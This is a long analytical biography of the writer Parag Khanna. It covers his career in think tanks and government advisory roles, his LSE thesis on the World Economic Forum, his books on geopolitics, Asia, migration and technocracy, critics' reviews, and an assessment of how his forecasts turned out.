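# Parag Khanna: education, career, books and companies

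## Education, think tanks and government advice

Parag Khanna is an Indian-born American writer and strategy adviser who has written or co-written seven books. He is the founder and chief executive of AlphaGeo, which uses artificial intelligence to analyse geographic data. Before running companies, he spent about two decades in and around policy institutions in New York, Geneva, Washington and Singapore. During that time he wrote a doctoral thesis at the London School of Economics (LSE) about the World Economic Forum, where he had worked. In it he examined how a private organisation comes to influence international policy, a question he has repeatedly returned to since.

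Most of the public record of those years comes from Khanna himself. The most detailed source is a month-by-month CV on his website. Conference organisers and institutes also publish shorter biographies, presumably based on text from him or his agents, since whole sentences recur across them. One of the longest is *Dr. Parag Khanna*, published by SEMI, the semiconductor industry's trade association. The CV and the SEMI biography agree on the order of his main posts but differ on some dates.

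| Post | Khanna's CV | SEMI biography |
|---|---|---|
| Council on Foreign Relations | Aug 1999 – Oct 2000 | 1999–2000 |
| World Economic Forum | Nov 2000 – Jan 2006 | 2000–2002 |
| Brookings Institution | Sept 2002 – Jan 2006 | 2002–2005 |
| New America Foundation | Feb 2006 – July 2015 | 2006–2015 |
| US special operations forces | May – Aug 2007 | 2007 |
| Lee Kuan Yew School, Singapore | Adjunct professor 2013–2015; senior research fellow July 2015 – Dec 2018 | Senior research fellow 2013–2018 |

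Some differences between the biographies are trivial. For example, the CV dates a fellowship from Germany's Bosch foundation to 2017, while the speakers' bureau Premium Speakers dates it to 2015–16. The five-year entry for the Forum matters more because it affects how to read the thesis.

### Georgetown and the Council on Foreign Relations

Khanna comes from Kanpur, in northern India, and grew up in the United Arab Emirates, New York and Germany. In 1995 he entered Georgetown University's School of Foreign Service in Washington, where he majored in diplomacy and international security and minored in philosophy. He spent 1997–98 at the Freie Universität in Berlin and graduated from Georgetown in 1999. He returned there for a master's degree in security studies between 2003 and 2005, when he was already a fellow at Brookings.

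His first job after college was at the Council on Foreign Relations in New York, a membership organisation and think tank, meaning an institute that studies public policy and tries to influence it. Think-tank fellows usually serve fixed terms, during which they write articles and books, brief officials and hold meetings. Some have a salary and an office. Others, with titles such as visiting or non-resident fellow, get an affiliation and a platform but keep another job, so one person can hold several fellowships at once. IFLA's *Parag Khanna*, a biography for the library federation's 2013 conference, lists him at the New America Foundation, the LSE's foreign-policy centre, the European Council on Foreign Relations and the Singapore Institute of International Affairs, and as an adjunct professor. Such a list is better evidence of someone's connections than of how much work they did at any one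 place.

Khanna was a research associate at the Council, not yet a fellow. According to the American Academy in Berlin, which hosted him in 2008 and 2009, he worked on terrorism, defence policy, conflict resolution in Central Asia and US policy towards South Asia. The US military sends officers to the Council as visiting fellows, and in 1999 Khanna became research assistant to the Army's fellow, Stanley McChrystal, then a little-known colonel. A few years later, McChrystal was commanding Joint Special Operations Command, the headquarters for the US military's most secretive raiding units, and Khanna says McChrystal invited him to deploy with it.

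Khanna told this story to Council members in a 2025 talk, transcribed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Stability of Nations and the Next World Order*. He offered it as proof that he had never had a master plan, and described his career as "one accident after the other". He also thinks he coined "geopolitical marketplace", the organising idea of his first book, in the Council's New York office. Council members would be hard to mislead about a Council job, but the account of McChrystal's invitation comes from Khanna himself.

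### Geneva, Washington and a deployment

In November 2000 Khanna joined the staff of the World Economic Forum, the Swiss foundation that holds the annual meeting of executives and politicians at Davos. He worked in Geneva, specialising in scenario and risk planning, which examines how an organisation would fare in several plausible futures. Most biographies say he left in 2002 for the Brookings Institution in Washington, one of the oldest American think tanks, but his CV lists him at both until January 2006. *Parag Khanna*, an author biography in the online magazine The Globalist, explains the overlap. As Global Governance Fellow at Brookings, he managed the Forum's Global Governance Initiative, so his service at the Forum is better counted as five years.

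In February 2006 he moved to the New America Foundation, a Washington think tank, where he directed a programme also called the Global Governance Initiative. Accounts differ on whether he stayed until 2012 or 2015. New America's *Parag Khanna* confirms that he was a National Fellow and a Senior Research Fellow but gives no dates. The CV and SEMI both give 2015, and the 2013 conference biography still lists him in the post, which is evidence against 2012.

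The deployment came during this fellowship. Khanna's CV lists it as a Defense Department job, senior geopolitical adviser to special operations forces in Iraq and Afghanistan, at grade GS-14, the second-highest grade on the standard civil-service pay scale. He therefore went as a civilian, and for about four months, though some biographies say only "during 2007". Most biographies say he worked for US Special Operations Forces, which is a general term. WGBH's *Parag Khanna*, an early biography from the Boston broadcaster, names US Special Operations Command, the headquarters above all such forces, and Khanna himself in 2025 named Joint Special Operations Command, which sits beneath it. One posting could fit all three descriptions. They all seem to come from Khanna, though, and there is no better source for the pay grade and dates than his CV.

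### The thesis on the World Economic Forum

Khanna began his doctorate in 2007, a year after he stopped working for the Forum, and completed it in November 2010. His supervisor was David Held, a political theorist who had long argued for democratic institutions above the nation state. Biographies usually call the degree a PhD in international relations, which fits its subject, but the LSE's library and Khanna's CV both list it under the Department of Government.

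Khanna (2010), in *The World Economic Forum*, asks how a private body that sets up its own policy process and gets states to join it acquires enough authority to become an "anchor of global governance". Far fewer scholars had studied such bodies than had studied companies and civil groups that lobby governments or provide public goods that governments fail to provide. In those cases, states still own the process. The Forum cannot legislate, tax or sign a treaty, so any authority it has must come from other people's willingness to treat it as a place where policy gets made.

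In multi-stakeholder governance, companies and civil society groups sit beside governments in the bodies that make international policy. Khanna used the Forum's first forty years as a case study and traced the growth of its activities in three categories.

- Convening: the Forum brings officials, executives and campaigners together at its summits.
- Facilitation: it helps those who have met to set up joint initiatives.
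- Norm entrepreneurship: it promotes standards for others to adopt. Some are procedural, about who ought to take part in a decision, and some substantive, about what the decision ought to be.

In January 1999, Kofi Annan, then the UN secretary-general, proposed a compact between the UN and business in a speech at Davos. The proposal grew into the UN Global Compact, a joint scheme that asked companies to accept a set of principles for their conduct.

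Khanna then examined whether changes in the Forum's mission statements and business model had let it adapt to its constituents while making it more neutral among them and more independent of any one. He concluded that the Forum, in moving from a management conference to a fuller multi-stakeholder body, had won enough recognition to become "a unique non-state hub of global policy processes". He also asked whether bodies like it could go beyond supplementing intergovernmental organisations and become the main legitimate sites for dealings between states and everyone else.

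The claims that the Forum has authority and that it has legitimacy need different evidence. Observation can show whether it has authority, in the sense that powerful people attend and act on what happens there. It is much harder to establish that it has legitimacy, in the sense that people who were never invited have reason to accept the results. The test of independence has a similar weakness, because a foundation funded by the fees of many companies may well be independent of each one and still depend on business as a class.

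### The accountability objection

In *Multi-Stakeholder Governance*, an essay for the Transnational Institute, Gleckman (2016) challenges the second claim by criticizing the Global Redesign Initiative, a Forum project that began in 2009, while Khanna was writing. Over eighteen months, the project produced a 600-page report proposing that multi-stakeholder governance partly replace decisions between governments. Gleckman accepts consultation, in which companies and civil groups advise or lobby and governments decide, but objects when the group being consulted takes over handling the problem.

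Gleckman argues that in a treaty body, everyone knows who may decide. Only governments vote, each has rules for naming its delegates, and conventions go to national parliaments for ratification. In a multi-stakeholder body, the sponsor tends to choose which kinds of participant belong and then pick the individuals informally. Groups that would resist the likely outcome, or suffer from it, can be excluded from the start. Gleckman finds no clear rules on accountability, responsibility, representation or how to settle disputes. The Forum's own theory doesn't help much either. Its founder, Klaus Schwab, explained stakeholders in 1971 with a diagram that has the company in the centre. Most of the parties around it have commercial ties to the company, and "government and society" share a single oval.

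Gleckman allows that some of these bodies get results. The Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber, changed a significant part of the world market, and the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria raised considerable new money, though it somewhat weakened the standing of the World Health Organization. A defender could argue from this that effective bodies with untidy procedures are better than deadlocked ones. Khanna instead argued in a 2012 journal article, *How Multi-Stakeholder is Global Policy?*, that the financial crisis had shown how far governments and the firms they regulate depend on each other, and that private bodies were already helping to write and apply the rules. One of his examples was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which polices American stockbrokers.

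That is a fair description of how regulation works, but it doesn't address Gleckman's complaint. The stockbrokers' regulator answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency that answers to Congress. Nobody oversees the Forum in this way when it convenes a group to settle an international question.

*Constructing business authority in global governance* (2025) gives a less flattering account of the source of the Forum's authority, drawing on the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's work on how prestige turns into power. In its account, the Forum had gained enough standing to spread its own vocabulary, including "multistakeholderism", and this vocabulary made both the Forum and business in general look like natural participants in government. Khanna's thesis describes the same activity as norm entrepreneurship. The two accounts differ on whether the Forum was an organisation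 earning trust or an interest group making its own case.

### Khanna's own ties to the Forum

Khanna worked for the World Economic Forum until 2006, and it named him a Young Global Leader in 2009, the year before he finished his thesis. The Forum gives this title to people under about forty from business, politics, the arts and research, who join a network with its own meetings for several years. Khanna's term ran to 2014. In January 2011, two months after his doctorate, he published the article "Don't Hate on Davos" in *Foreign Policy*.

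None of this makes the thesis wrong. A former employee knows how invitations get made and which initiatives exist only on paper, and that knowledge improves an account of how the institution works. But a reader should want support for the verdict on the Forum's neutrality from someone with less history there.

He later sat on two of the Forum's expert panels, the Global Agenda Council on Geoeconomics (the use of economic means for political ends) and the Global Future Council on Mobility, and on the advisory board of its urban development initiative. The agenda councils bring together executives, academics, officials and civil groups to draft proposals on a theme, but have no formal power. Gleckman uses them as one of his main examples because the Forum's secretariat chooses every member. In January 2026, Khanna spoke on panels at FT Live and Poland House during the Forum's annual meeting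 in Davos, according to *Roundtable at the LSE Global School of Sustainability* (2026), on his website.

### Advising Washington and Singapore

Some of his advisory work for governments is officially recorded, but his work for the US National Intelligence Council, the American intelligence agencies' centre for long-range analysis, is thinly documented. Every four years since 1997, the council has published *Global Trends*, a public report on the forces likely to shape the next two decades, for each administration to use early in its term. The council's *Welcome to Global Trends 2040* describes the purpose as preparing readers for a range of possible futures, without a specific prediction.

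Helena, which lists Khanna as a member, describes him in its profile *Parag Khanna* as an adviser to the National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends 2030*. SEMI dates the work to the early 2010s, which fits that edition, and the Carnegie Council's *Parag Khanna* describes him as an adviser to the intelligence council without naming an edition. His CV omits the role, though it is detailed enough to include his captaincy of his school tennis team. The claim is plausible because, according to *Global Trends 2030*, the report drew on public, private and academic sources. "Adviser" could mean a sustained role or a workshop or two.

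Khanna was first a visiting fellow at the National University of Singapore's Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy in June 2006. Accounts differ on whether he joined the school in 2012 or 2013. The Singapore Economic Development Board's *Asia is where the action is* reports that he moved to the city in 2012 on a one-way ticket and joined the school afterwards, which probably explains the earlier date. The 2013 conference biography lists him as an adjunct professor there, which matches the CV. He became a senior research fellow at the school's Centre on Asia and Globalisation in July 2015. SEMI combines the two jobs in a single entry for 2013 to 2018.

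From that post he joined a subcommittee of the Committee on the Future Economy, which the Singapore government set up in 2016 to recommend a long-term economic strategy. His subcommittee, on the future of connectivity, was one of five announced in the Singapore Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Committee On The Future Economy Sets Up Five Subcommittees* (2016). Biographies often say, less exactly, that he served on the committee. His book of that year was on a similar subject, the transport, energy and communications links that join cities and supply chains across borders.

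The committee's final report, from Singapore's Ministry of Trade and Industry, confirms his membership and his title at the school. It lists 26 members, including the heads of Singapore Airlines, Changi Airport Group and the Singapore Exchange, and Khanna is the only one with a university post. Company representatives served alongside ministers, much as in the bodies he had studied at the LSE. But the government had created this committee and could reject its recommendations, and a cabinet minister co-chaired it with a partner from the Boston Consulting Group.

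## The books on world order, Asia and migration

Khanna became widely known in January 2008, while he was at the New America Foundation and still working on his doctorate. The *New York Times Magazine* ran "Waving Goodbye to Hegemony", an extract from his first book, *The Second World: Empires and Influence in the New Global Order*, as its cover story. Khanna argued that America had already lost its hegemony, or dominance over all other states. He wrote that Hillary Clinton, John McCain or Barack Obama, then competing in the presidential primaries, could do very little about it.

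The essay helped Khanna gain international acclaim, according to The Wire China's *Parag Khanna on Being Blinded by a China-Centric Bias* (2020). When he spoke in New York in April 2008, his host said the book had "caused quite a stir" since the extract appeared, according to Carnegie Council's *The Second World* (2008).

Much of the early praise came from people who knew him. The blogger Abu Muqawama, who wrote *Waving Goodbye to Hegemony* (2008), was a friend, and The Washington Note's *America Diminished* was by a New America colleague. Later in 2008, *Esquire* named him one of the 75 most influential people of the century. The announcement on his website, *Esquire's 75 Most Influential People of the 21st Century*, added a tribute from Steve Coll, then New America's president. Blogs with no obvious tie to him were interested but less enthusiastic. Duck of Minerva's *The emerging multipolar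 order* (2008) credited him with spotting many of the period's main trends, while Zenpundit's *Parag Khanna's Global Vision* called his essay "overly deterministic".

Mines (2011) reported in *New Diplomacy for New Diplomats* that a 2009 survey of foreign-policy thinkers ranked Khanna second to Francis Fukuyama as a potential new "Mr. X". The diplomat George Kennan used the pseudonym "X" for his 1947 article, which shaped America's Cold War policy.

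Khanna has since written four more books on world order, Asia and migration. His other two books, *Hybrid Reality* and *Technocracy in America*, are about technology and government.

### The Second World and the geopolitical marketplace

In *The Second World*, Khanna describes the United States, the European Union and China as the three leading powers. They compete for countries such as Russia, Turkey, Brazil, Saudi Arabia and Malaysia, which lie between the rich core of the world economy and its poor periphery. "Second world" meant the communist bloc during the Cold War, but Khanna uses it for countries that are partly rich and partly poor. He expects their choices to decide which power comes out ahead. He spent two years travelling through about 40 of them.

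Kazakhstan is one of his best examples. In *Waving Goodbye to Hegemony*, Khanna describes China buying Kazakh oil, America bidding for defence contracts, and Europe offering steady investment while withholding the recognition that the country's president wanted. Western oil companies had fallen behind schedule on the huge Kashagan field and were offering at least $4 billion and a large block of shares in compensation, but the government still wanted more.

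He called this contest the geopolitical marketplace. In 2025 he told the Council on Foreign Relations that countries now compete to provide what people used to call global public goods, such as a reserve currency or safe sea lanes. "Marketplace" suits most of what Khanna describes better than "public goods" does, because economists define a public good as something that nobody can be kept from using, and a seller can refuse anyone an arms contract, a loan or a telephone network.

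Khanna's marketplace describes how countries other than the great powers behave, while ordinary multipolarity describes only how many great powers there are. A world with several great powers could still lock smaller countries into rival blocs, as happened in Europe before 1914. In Khanna's marketplace, a country can buy weapons from one power, sell oil to another and borrow from a third, a practice he calls multi-alignment. His 2024 essay *The Coming Entropy Of Our World Order* cites Saudi Arabia's energy and weapons deals with Russia, China and India, and Japan's request, despite being an American ally, for an exemption from the Western price cap on Russian oil.

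Khanna's idea has broadened over time. In 2008 he identified three main sellers and called their contest a "multipolar battle", so his idea differed little from multipolarity. By 2024 he counted more than a dozen primary and secondary powers, and nearly any country could supply something.

This wider version survives some of the criticism of multipolarity. *The Multipolar Delusion* (Mohan, 2026) disputes the common assumption that power is now spread across several centres. Even if Mohan is right and America remains far ahead, other countries can still shop around for partners. *The Arrival of the Multi-order World and Its Geopolitical Implications* (Flockhart, 2026) presents a stronger challenge by describing a world of several orders, in which relations inside each order matter as much as relations between them. A country that belongs to the EU or depends on an American security guarantee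 has commitments that a customer doesn't have, and Khanna's picture doesn't easily account for them.

Khanna described the competition in Central Asia as one where "values seem not to matter". Heinze (2008), in *Goodbye Hegemony, Hello*, accepted much of his account of American decline but replied that this kind of power politics would continue to push human rights aside. When a questioner raised the issue at the Council in 2025, Khanna said that each society would define its own values, and that investment and exchanges change a country more than sanctions do. His answer addresses which methods work, but not what anyone should do when a profitable customer abuses its citizens.

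### How to Run the World and its critics

*How to Run the World: Charting a Course to the Next Renaissance* (2011) extends the argument of his thesis on the World Economic Forum. Khanna thinks the world is entering a "postmodern Middle Ages". In medieval Europe, emperors, popes, cities and merchant leagues all held authority over the same people and places, and he sees companies, charities and rich individuals taking on similar roles today. He proposes "mega-diplomacy", in which coalitions of governments, companies and civil groups tackle problems without waiting for the United Nations.

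In India, for example, banks were helping to stabilise the electricity supply because their cash machines needed it. In Peru, multinational mining companies were training mayors in financial management. Both cases come from Reid's review, *Davos Boy*, and Reid found such stories illuminating. The Peruvian case also shows why Gleckman's objection to multi-stakeholder bodies applies here. A mining company has its own interests in how a mayor runs a town, and nobody elected the company to train mayors.

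Reid complained that Khanna exaggerated how far power had moved away from states. Governments' stimulus packages had rescued the world economy after the financial crisis, and many of the private groups Khanna admired spent their time lobbying governments. Khanna also praised the campaign group Avaaz for pressing Asia-Pacific governments to cut emissions and China to change its policy on Darfur, without mentioning that both campaigns had failed.

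Reid also thought Khanna had cause and effect backwards on regional organisations. Khanna wrote that there is order where these organisations are strong and chaos where they are weak. Reid answered that peace comes first and makes them possible, as it did in Europe after 1945. The correlation would look the same whichever came first, so it can't support Khanna's advice to build such organisations in places still at war.

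Leon Wieseltier, the literary editor of *The New Republic*, was harsher. In *The New Thinking*, his February 2011 column for the magazine, he treated the book as a symptom of a fashion for novelty and defended "the power of the democratically regulated state". That October the magazine put Khanna on its list of over-rated thinkers, calling the book "a self-congratulatory anthology of clichés and platitudes". Alex Pareene, who quoted the entry in Salon's *The New Republic's hack list equal parts fun and annoying* (2011), thought several other entries were there to provoke liberals but was even ruder about Khanna than the magazine was.

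The list is weak evidence about Khanna, though biographies often cite it as a verdict on him. Its entry mostly repeats Wieseltier's column, which had already called the book self-adoring and an anthology of platitudes. Reid's review ran in the same magazine, but he worked for *Foreign Affairs* and made arguments that a reader can check. Escobar's *Asia Times* review, *The Neo-Renaissance Man*, praised Khanna's open mind and his first-hand knowledge of the places he wrote about.

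### Connectography

*Connectography: Mapping the Future of Global Civilization* (2016) completed what Khanna regards as a trilogy on world order. He argues in it that connectivity, in the form of transport, energy and communications links, is now a better guide to how the world works than political borders. At the Council in 2025 he summed up the book's principle as a "global urban network civilization", and suggested that the world is better described as about 600 provinces, cities and other administrative zones than as 200 states.

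A five-metre map covering a wall of Khanna's living room in Singapore shows pipelines, shipping routes, and transport and telecommunications links. According to The Peak's *Why AlphaGeo CEO Dr Parag Khanna believes geography holds the key*, he expects cities and markets to grow fastest where the most lines cross. Countries therefore compete to have the lines run through them, which he calls competitive connectivity.

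Recent trade disputes give the book mixed support. In *What Comes After America*, Maçães (2026) recounts how Chinese export controls on rare earths in 2025 exposed European industry's dependence on supply chains it did not control. When the Dutch government seized the chipmaker Nexperia, production lines across the European car industry were briefly at risk. Khanna is right that such links matter a great deal. In both cases, though, a government acting within its own borders interrupted them, and the companies that relied on them could do little. Khanna partly concedes this, saying that sovereignty matters at some times and not at others, but he does not specify when.

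### The Future Is Asian

By 2019 Khanna had lived in Singapore for several years. In *The Future Is Asian: Commerce, Conflict and Culture in the 21st Century*, he argues that Asian countries are rebuilding ties with one another that colonialism and the Cold War broke. Carnegie Council's *The Future is Asian, with Parag Khanna* (2019) describes an Asian system of many civilisations, from Japan to Saudi Arabia. Khanna, whom the Council quotes, calls this "the Asianization of Asia" and considers it a bigger story than the rise of China.

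Khanna cited trade as evidence for this as early as 2008, writing that commerce within the triangle of India, Japan and Australia had overtaken commerce across the Pacific. At the time he placed China at the centre of that triangle, wrote of a "Greater Chinese Co-Prosperity Sphere" and dismissed India as decades behind, but the later book gives India, Japan and the Gulf states a much larger part. In *Asia in the Roaring Twenties*, an essay that followed the book, Khanna wrote that China's expansion rested on economic ties, without colonies like the British Empire's or a network of formal allies like America's.

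Khanna told The Peak in early 2026 that Asia had done "an excellent job" of containing political disputes while its economies grew together, and he did not expect that to change during the year. By April there had been a war in Iran, which is well within Asia as his book defines it. He could fairly say that this was a different kind of conflict, because he was talking about tension between major Asian powers and the war involved the United States. But he counts the Gulf as part of Asia when he describes its oil and investment, so he should also count it when he judges how well Asia contains disputes.

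### MOVE

In *MOVE: The Forces Uprooting Us* (2021), Khanna forecasts where people will move because of climate change, political upheaval, automation and the imbalance between ageing and youthful countries. The book grew out of a 2010 article, "Where Will You Live in 2050?", and his answer to that question was Michigan. He considers the Great Lakes close to the perfect place to live because they should cope with climate change better than most regions. He also warns that newcomers could price out existing residents, and that towns still recovering from the loss of industry may lack the money to build homes before the newcomers arrive.

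International climate agreements concentrate on cutting emissions, and Khanna told fDi Intelligence that they neglect adaptation. For him adaptation mainly means resettlement, because "to adapt is to move". He doesn't expect any global agreement to make resettlement easier, since control over who enters is the last power that every government, rich or poor, still has. He expects individual countries, neighbours and regional groups to keep setting migration policy.

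That makes his most dramatic prediction harder to believe. He expects some countries to become "vacant states", with borders but no permanent population, within the lifetimes of people alive today. Pacific islands are the obvious candidates, but he also names Yemen, Bolivia and Eritrea. A low-lying island state may have ten thousand inhabitants, while Yemen has about 40 million. If governments guard their borders as closely as he says, it is unclear which countries would admit so many people.

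His claim that the United States receives more climate migrants than any other country is also hard to check, because people who leave a farm after a drought may also be seeking higher wages or escaping violence. At the Council in 2025, a questioner from Flint, Michigan, described meeting newcomers who had left hotter states, but said climate might not be their only reason, since they had also found cheap, attractive houses.

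### His statements in 2026

Khanna has been making the medieval comparison since at least 2008, when he used it in *These are the new middle ages, not a new order*, an article for *The Guardian*. In the 2024 essay he combined it with the marketplace and called the combination entropy, the physicists' term for disorder. He means that more and more states, companies and other groups are acquiring military, financial and technological power. Elon Musk was one of his examples, since Ukraine relied on Musk's satellite internet service to defend itself against Russia.

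He returned to the theme in *Foreign Policy* in April 2026. According to the summary on his website, *Order Without Order*, he rejects the usual geopolitical labels in favour of "a new global Middle Ages". *The Age of Global Un-Order* (2026), a round-up of that month's articles, lists what is almost certainly the same essay under the headline "The Future Does Not Belong to America or China".

*Order Without an Order*, Lara Translate's automated summary of the essay, lists some of its examples, though it may paraphrase them inaccurately. One is that most South Asians living in the United Arab Emirates stayed there despite the war in Iran, which fits his description of cities that retain people and money. Another is Latin America, where the Trump administration blocked Chinese contracts and brought Venezuelan oil back to the United States within a few months.

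The Latin American case fits poorly with the marketplace idea. In 2008 Khanna wrote that global competition was rapidly eroding the Monroe Doctrine, America's old claim to keep outside powers out of the Americas. If the summary is accurate, America has since used its position to drive off a competitor without making a better offer. Canada faced similar pressure. Prime Minister Mark Carney announced a strategic partnership with China in January 2026, and Trump threatened a 100% tariff if the ties deepened, according to The Diplomatic Insight's *Davos 2026*. At the Munich Security Conference in February, Khanna told GZERO that "everyone is hedging, everyone is diversifying" (*Why countries are picking their own alliances*). The Canadian case supports his claim, but it also shows that hedging can seriously harm a country that trades mostly with one neighbour.

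In *Globalisation always wins* (2026), a Lowy Institute interview with Sam Roggeveen about the Iran war, Carney's speech at Davos and trade, Khanna maintained that every attempt to unwind globalisation ends up deepening it. He had told the National Press Foundation (2025) that commentators had wrongly declared globalisation over at least five times in 25 years. LaForge (2026), in *The New World Order*, agrees that globalisation seems to have survived both populism and the pandemic, but this is a weaker claim than Khanna's. To show that each attack on globalisation deepens it, Khanna would have to choose a measure, such as trade as a share of world output, and show that it rose after every attack.

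The political scientist Charles Kupchan, who shared a stage with Khanna in Miami in 2026, starts from a similar diagnosis. The Council on Foreign Relations' *New CFR Book by Charles A. Kupchan Provides a Guide* quotes his forecast of a globalised world with "no captain at the helm". Kupchan wants governments to start negotiating a replacement for the American-led order, while Khanna regards the search for a single order as a distraction from the order already forming.

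### How the forecasts turned out

At the Council in 2025, the moderator asked Khanna how he dealt with criticism. He answered that opinions didn't much interest him: "Did it play out or not play out?" He said predictions, forecasts, arguments and logic were "literally all I care about".

The 2008 essay is a good one to judge by that standard because it opens by describing the world in 2016 and gives another date for Russia.

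| Forecast | Date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The EU has "well over 30 members" | 2016 | It had 28, and has had 27 since Britain left in 2020 |
| China has absorbed Taiwan | 2016 | Taiwan still governs itself |
| Iran is nuclear | 2016 | Iran had no nuclear weapon |
| Afghanistan is stable | 2016 | The war continued, and the Taliban retook Kabul in 2021 |
| Russia's population is "not much larger than Turkey" | About 2025 | Russia has roughly 145 million people and Turkey about 86 million |

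In the 2016 passage, Khanna described only one future, in the present tense, to show readers where events were heading. A defender could call it a scenario, like those he worked on at the World Economic Forum, but planners normally compare several.

Khanna seems to have made his EU forecast by extrapolating from the union's growth. The EU had 27 members when he wrote, and he noted that it was growing by an average of one country a year. At that rate, it would have had about 35 members by 2016. It now has 27, the same number as when he wrote.

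The Russian forecast didn't follow from his own figures. He put the decline at half a million people a year or more. Russia had about 142 million people in 2008, so at that rate it would still have had more than 130 million in 2025, far more than Turkey. Khanna now distrusts such projections, and told The Peak that "the past is a very poor guide to the future". He remains gloomy about Russia, and wrote in 2024, without giving a date, that it might break into a patchwork of local authorities.

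Khanna has changed his mind about Taiwan. S2G Investments' *Geopolitical Flux and the Fragmented Global Economy* reports his view that war is becoming less likely as chipmaking spreads to other countries, because China would gain less by invading. He adds that America would also have less reason to defend the island. That could make an invasion more tempting, so the net effect on the risk of war is uncertain.

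His forecasts without dates have a better record, especially the central one in *The Second World*. As he predicted, countries such as Saudi Arabia and Turkey deal with several powers at once, and some of America's closest allies have begun to do the same. He was much less accurate about Europe, which he expected to gradually subdue Russia through trade and investment, without needing a common army. Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and Brookings' *Peril and possibility* (2026) points out that by January 2026 it had been fighting there for longer than the Soviet Union fought Nazi Germany. He also reported that officials in Brussels saw Europe as a balancer between America and China. Maçães writes that Europe's relations with China have collapsed since 2019 over human rights, trade and Beijing's support for Russia.

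It is too early to judge *MOVE* by the same standard. Khanna told the Council that the book forecasts migration over the next ten to forty years, so its earliest predictions are for about 2031.

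## Technology, technocracy and artificial intelligence

In 2012, Khanna and his wife, Ayesha Khanna, wrote *Hybrid Reality: Thriving in the Emerging Human-Technology Civilization*, a short e-book published by TED Books. The couple also ran the Hybrid Reality Institute, a consulting firm that advised clients on new technologies. The book presents technology as the main source of power in world politics. It also defends technocracy, or government in which trained experts hold much of the power. Khanna published a full book on technocracy in 2017.

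### Hybrid Reality

The Khannas think the Information Age is giving way to the Hybrid Age. *Hybrid reality* (2012), the Oxford Martin School's abstract of a lecture they gave that April, describes the Hybrid Age as the fifth major era in humanity's relations with technology. In this era, separate technologies are merging with one another, and people are merging with technology through things like prosthetics, implants and robots that take part in ordinary social life.

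Geotechnology is Khanna's term for the way technology shapes power among states, companies and societies. *The Power of Moore's Law in a World of Geotechnology* (Goodman and Khanna, 2013) compares it with two older subjects, geopolitics, which deals with territory, population and armed forces, and geoeconomics, which deals with output, trade balances and currency reserves. Geotechnology deals with inventions, from the stirrup to the internet, that can shift geopolitical or economic advantage. It also takes more account of groups that aren't states, because a company or a terrorist network can use new technology to gain influence with little money.

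In that essay, geotechnology forms a triangle with geopolitics and geoeconomics. In *Which Nation Has the Best 'Technik'?*, Khanna and Khanna (2012) go further and say that geotechnology now outweighs the other two. Their main example is China, which they call a superpower because it came to dominate manufacturing "through manpower, ingenuity and espionage" and invested the profits in weapons and other advanced technology. But population and trade surpluses belong to geopolitics and geoeconomics, so the example supports the triangle better than the stronger claim.

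The book's other main term, Technology Quotient or TQ, is modelled on IQ. In *Welcome to the Hybrid Age*, Honan explains that a person with high TQ can use new devices, adapt as they change and manage the privacy settings on a social network. For countries and companies, the Khannas prefer the German word *Technik*, meaning the skills and values that let a society absorb technology well. A country has good *Technik* if it has trained its people for the economy, and an oil company has it if it invests in green energy. According to PRP Channel's *We are in the "hybrid" era, the only weapon technology for global*, the book ranks Japan first for its readiness to live with robots, followed by Singapore, Finland, Israel, India and the United States.

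In *Hybrid Reality*, Khanna and Khanna present two possible futures, either a global class struggle over technology or a "Pax Technologica" of openness and fair access. They argue that the outcome depends above all on spreading TQ. Their argument therefore relies heavily on a quality that has no agreed test, and Honan's examples are closer to questions people might ask themselves than to a scale.

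In the *WIRED UK* article *So Long, Information Age. Hello, Hybrid Age*, Khanna asked which sector would produce the first trillion-dollar company. He doubted that it was wise to bet against drugs or shale gas, and urged readers to take more investment risks outside information technology. In 2018 Apple became the first American company to reach that value, followed by Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet. His attention to Chinese industrial policy has held up better. He and Ayesha Khanna suggested that people might look back on China's twelfth five-year plan, with its $1.5 trillion for seven industries, as the key document of the early twenty-first century. Few people now single out that plan, but China has since become the leading maker of electric cars and extended its lead in solar panels.

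### Morozov's review

Evgeny Morozov, a Belarusian-born critic of Silicon Valley, reviewed the book in The New Republic in August 2012. *The Naked and the TED* called it a "pamphlet" and Khanna an "intellectual impostor". The magazine had already published criticism of Khanna in Wieseltier's column, Reid's review and the list of over-rated thinkers.

Beneath the insults, Morozov makes two arguments that the book is empty. The first is that *Technik* can mean almost anything. He quotes a sentence saying that good *Technik* requires, among other things, "technology preparedness", which is close to saying that it requires itself. The second is that technology has always been part of how people live. The philosopher José Ortega y Gasset wrote as much in 1939 and the bioethicist Daniel Callahan in 1971. If they were right, people and technology were never separate, so there was no earlier age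 for a Hybrid Age to replace. The Khannas could answer that a pacemaker joins a person to technology more closely than a plough does, but they would then need to say how close the connection must be to start a new era.

On politics, Morozov argues that the book is contemptuous of democracy. It praises China's five-year plan without mentioning Charter 08, the Chinese dissidents' manifesto for constitutional government. It calls Singapore "seamlessly efficient" without mentioning how its first prime minister, Lee Kuan Yew, stopped anyone who threatened that order. It describes Argentina, Hungary and Thailand as "nonfunctional democracies" that better-designed technocracies might replace, and presents "technocrats with term limits" as the lesson China can teach the West.

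Morozov found it offensive even to suggest that China's rulers had term limits. He was partly unfair, because the constitution then allowed a president only two terms, and Hu Jintao gave up the party leadership on schedule in November 2012. But the Khannas had relied on a safeguard that China's rulers could remove. The legislature abolished the limit in 2018, and Xi Jinping began a third term as president in 2023.

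Morozov also objected that the book treats technologists who advise governments as neutral experts. One of its examples is the publisher Tim O'Reilly, who advised Washington on opening up government data. Morozov pointed out that O'Reilly's company might profit from the policy. This objection resembles Gleckman's complaint about companies in multi-stakeholder bodies and is probably the most useful part of the review.

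Morozov's harsh style is a reason to check his quotations, but not to dismiss them. In Columbia Journalism Review's *Evgeny vs. the internet* (2014), he says that part of his job is "to raise the cost of producing bullshit" through ridicule and harsh reviews. Joshua Cohen, who brought him to Stanford on a fellowship, told the magazine that nothing Morozov had written would survive the scrutiny he gives other people's work. Others also disagree about *Hybrid Reality*. The science writer Carl Zimmer (2012), who had panned another TED book, wrote that he could see why Morozov scorned this one. *The Hybrid Age* (Preziosa, 2025), by a former head of the Italian air force, treats the Khannas' concept as a valuable way to understand power today.

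Khanna does not seem to have replied to Morozov directly, but he did return to technocracy, the subject that had angered Morozov most. In 2025 he told the Council on Foreign Relations that he had written a whole book trying to defend the word.

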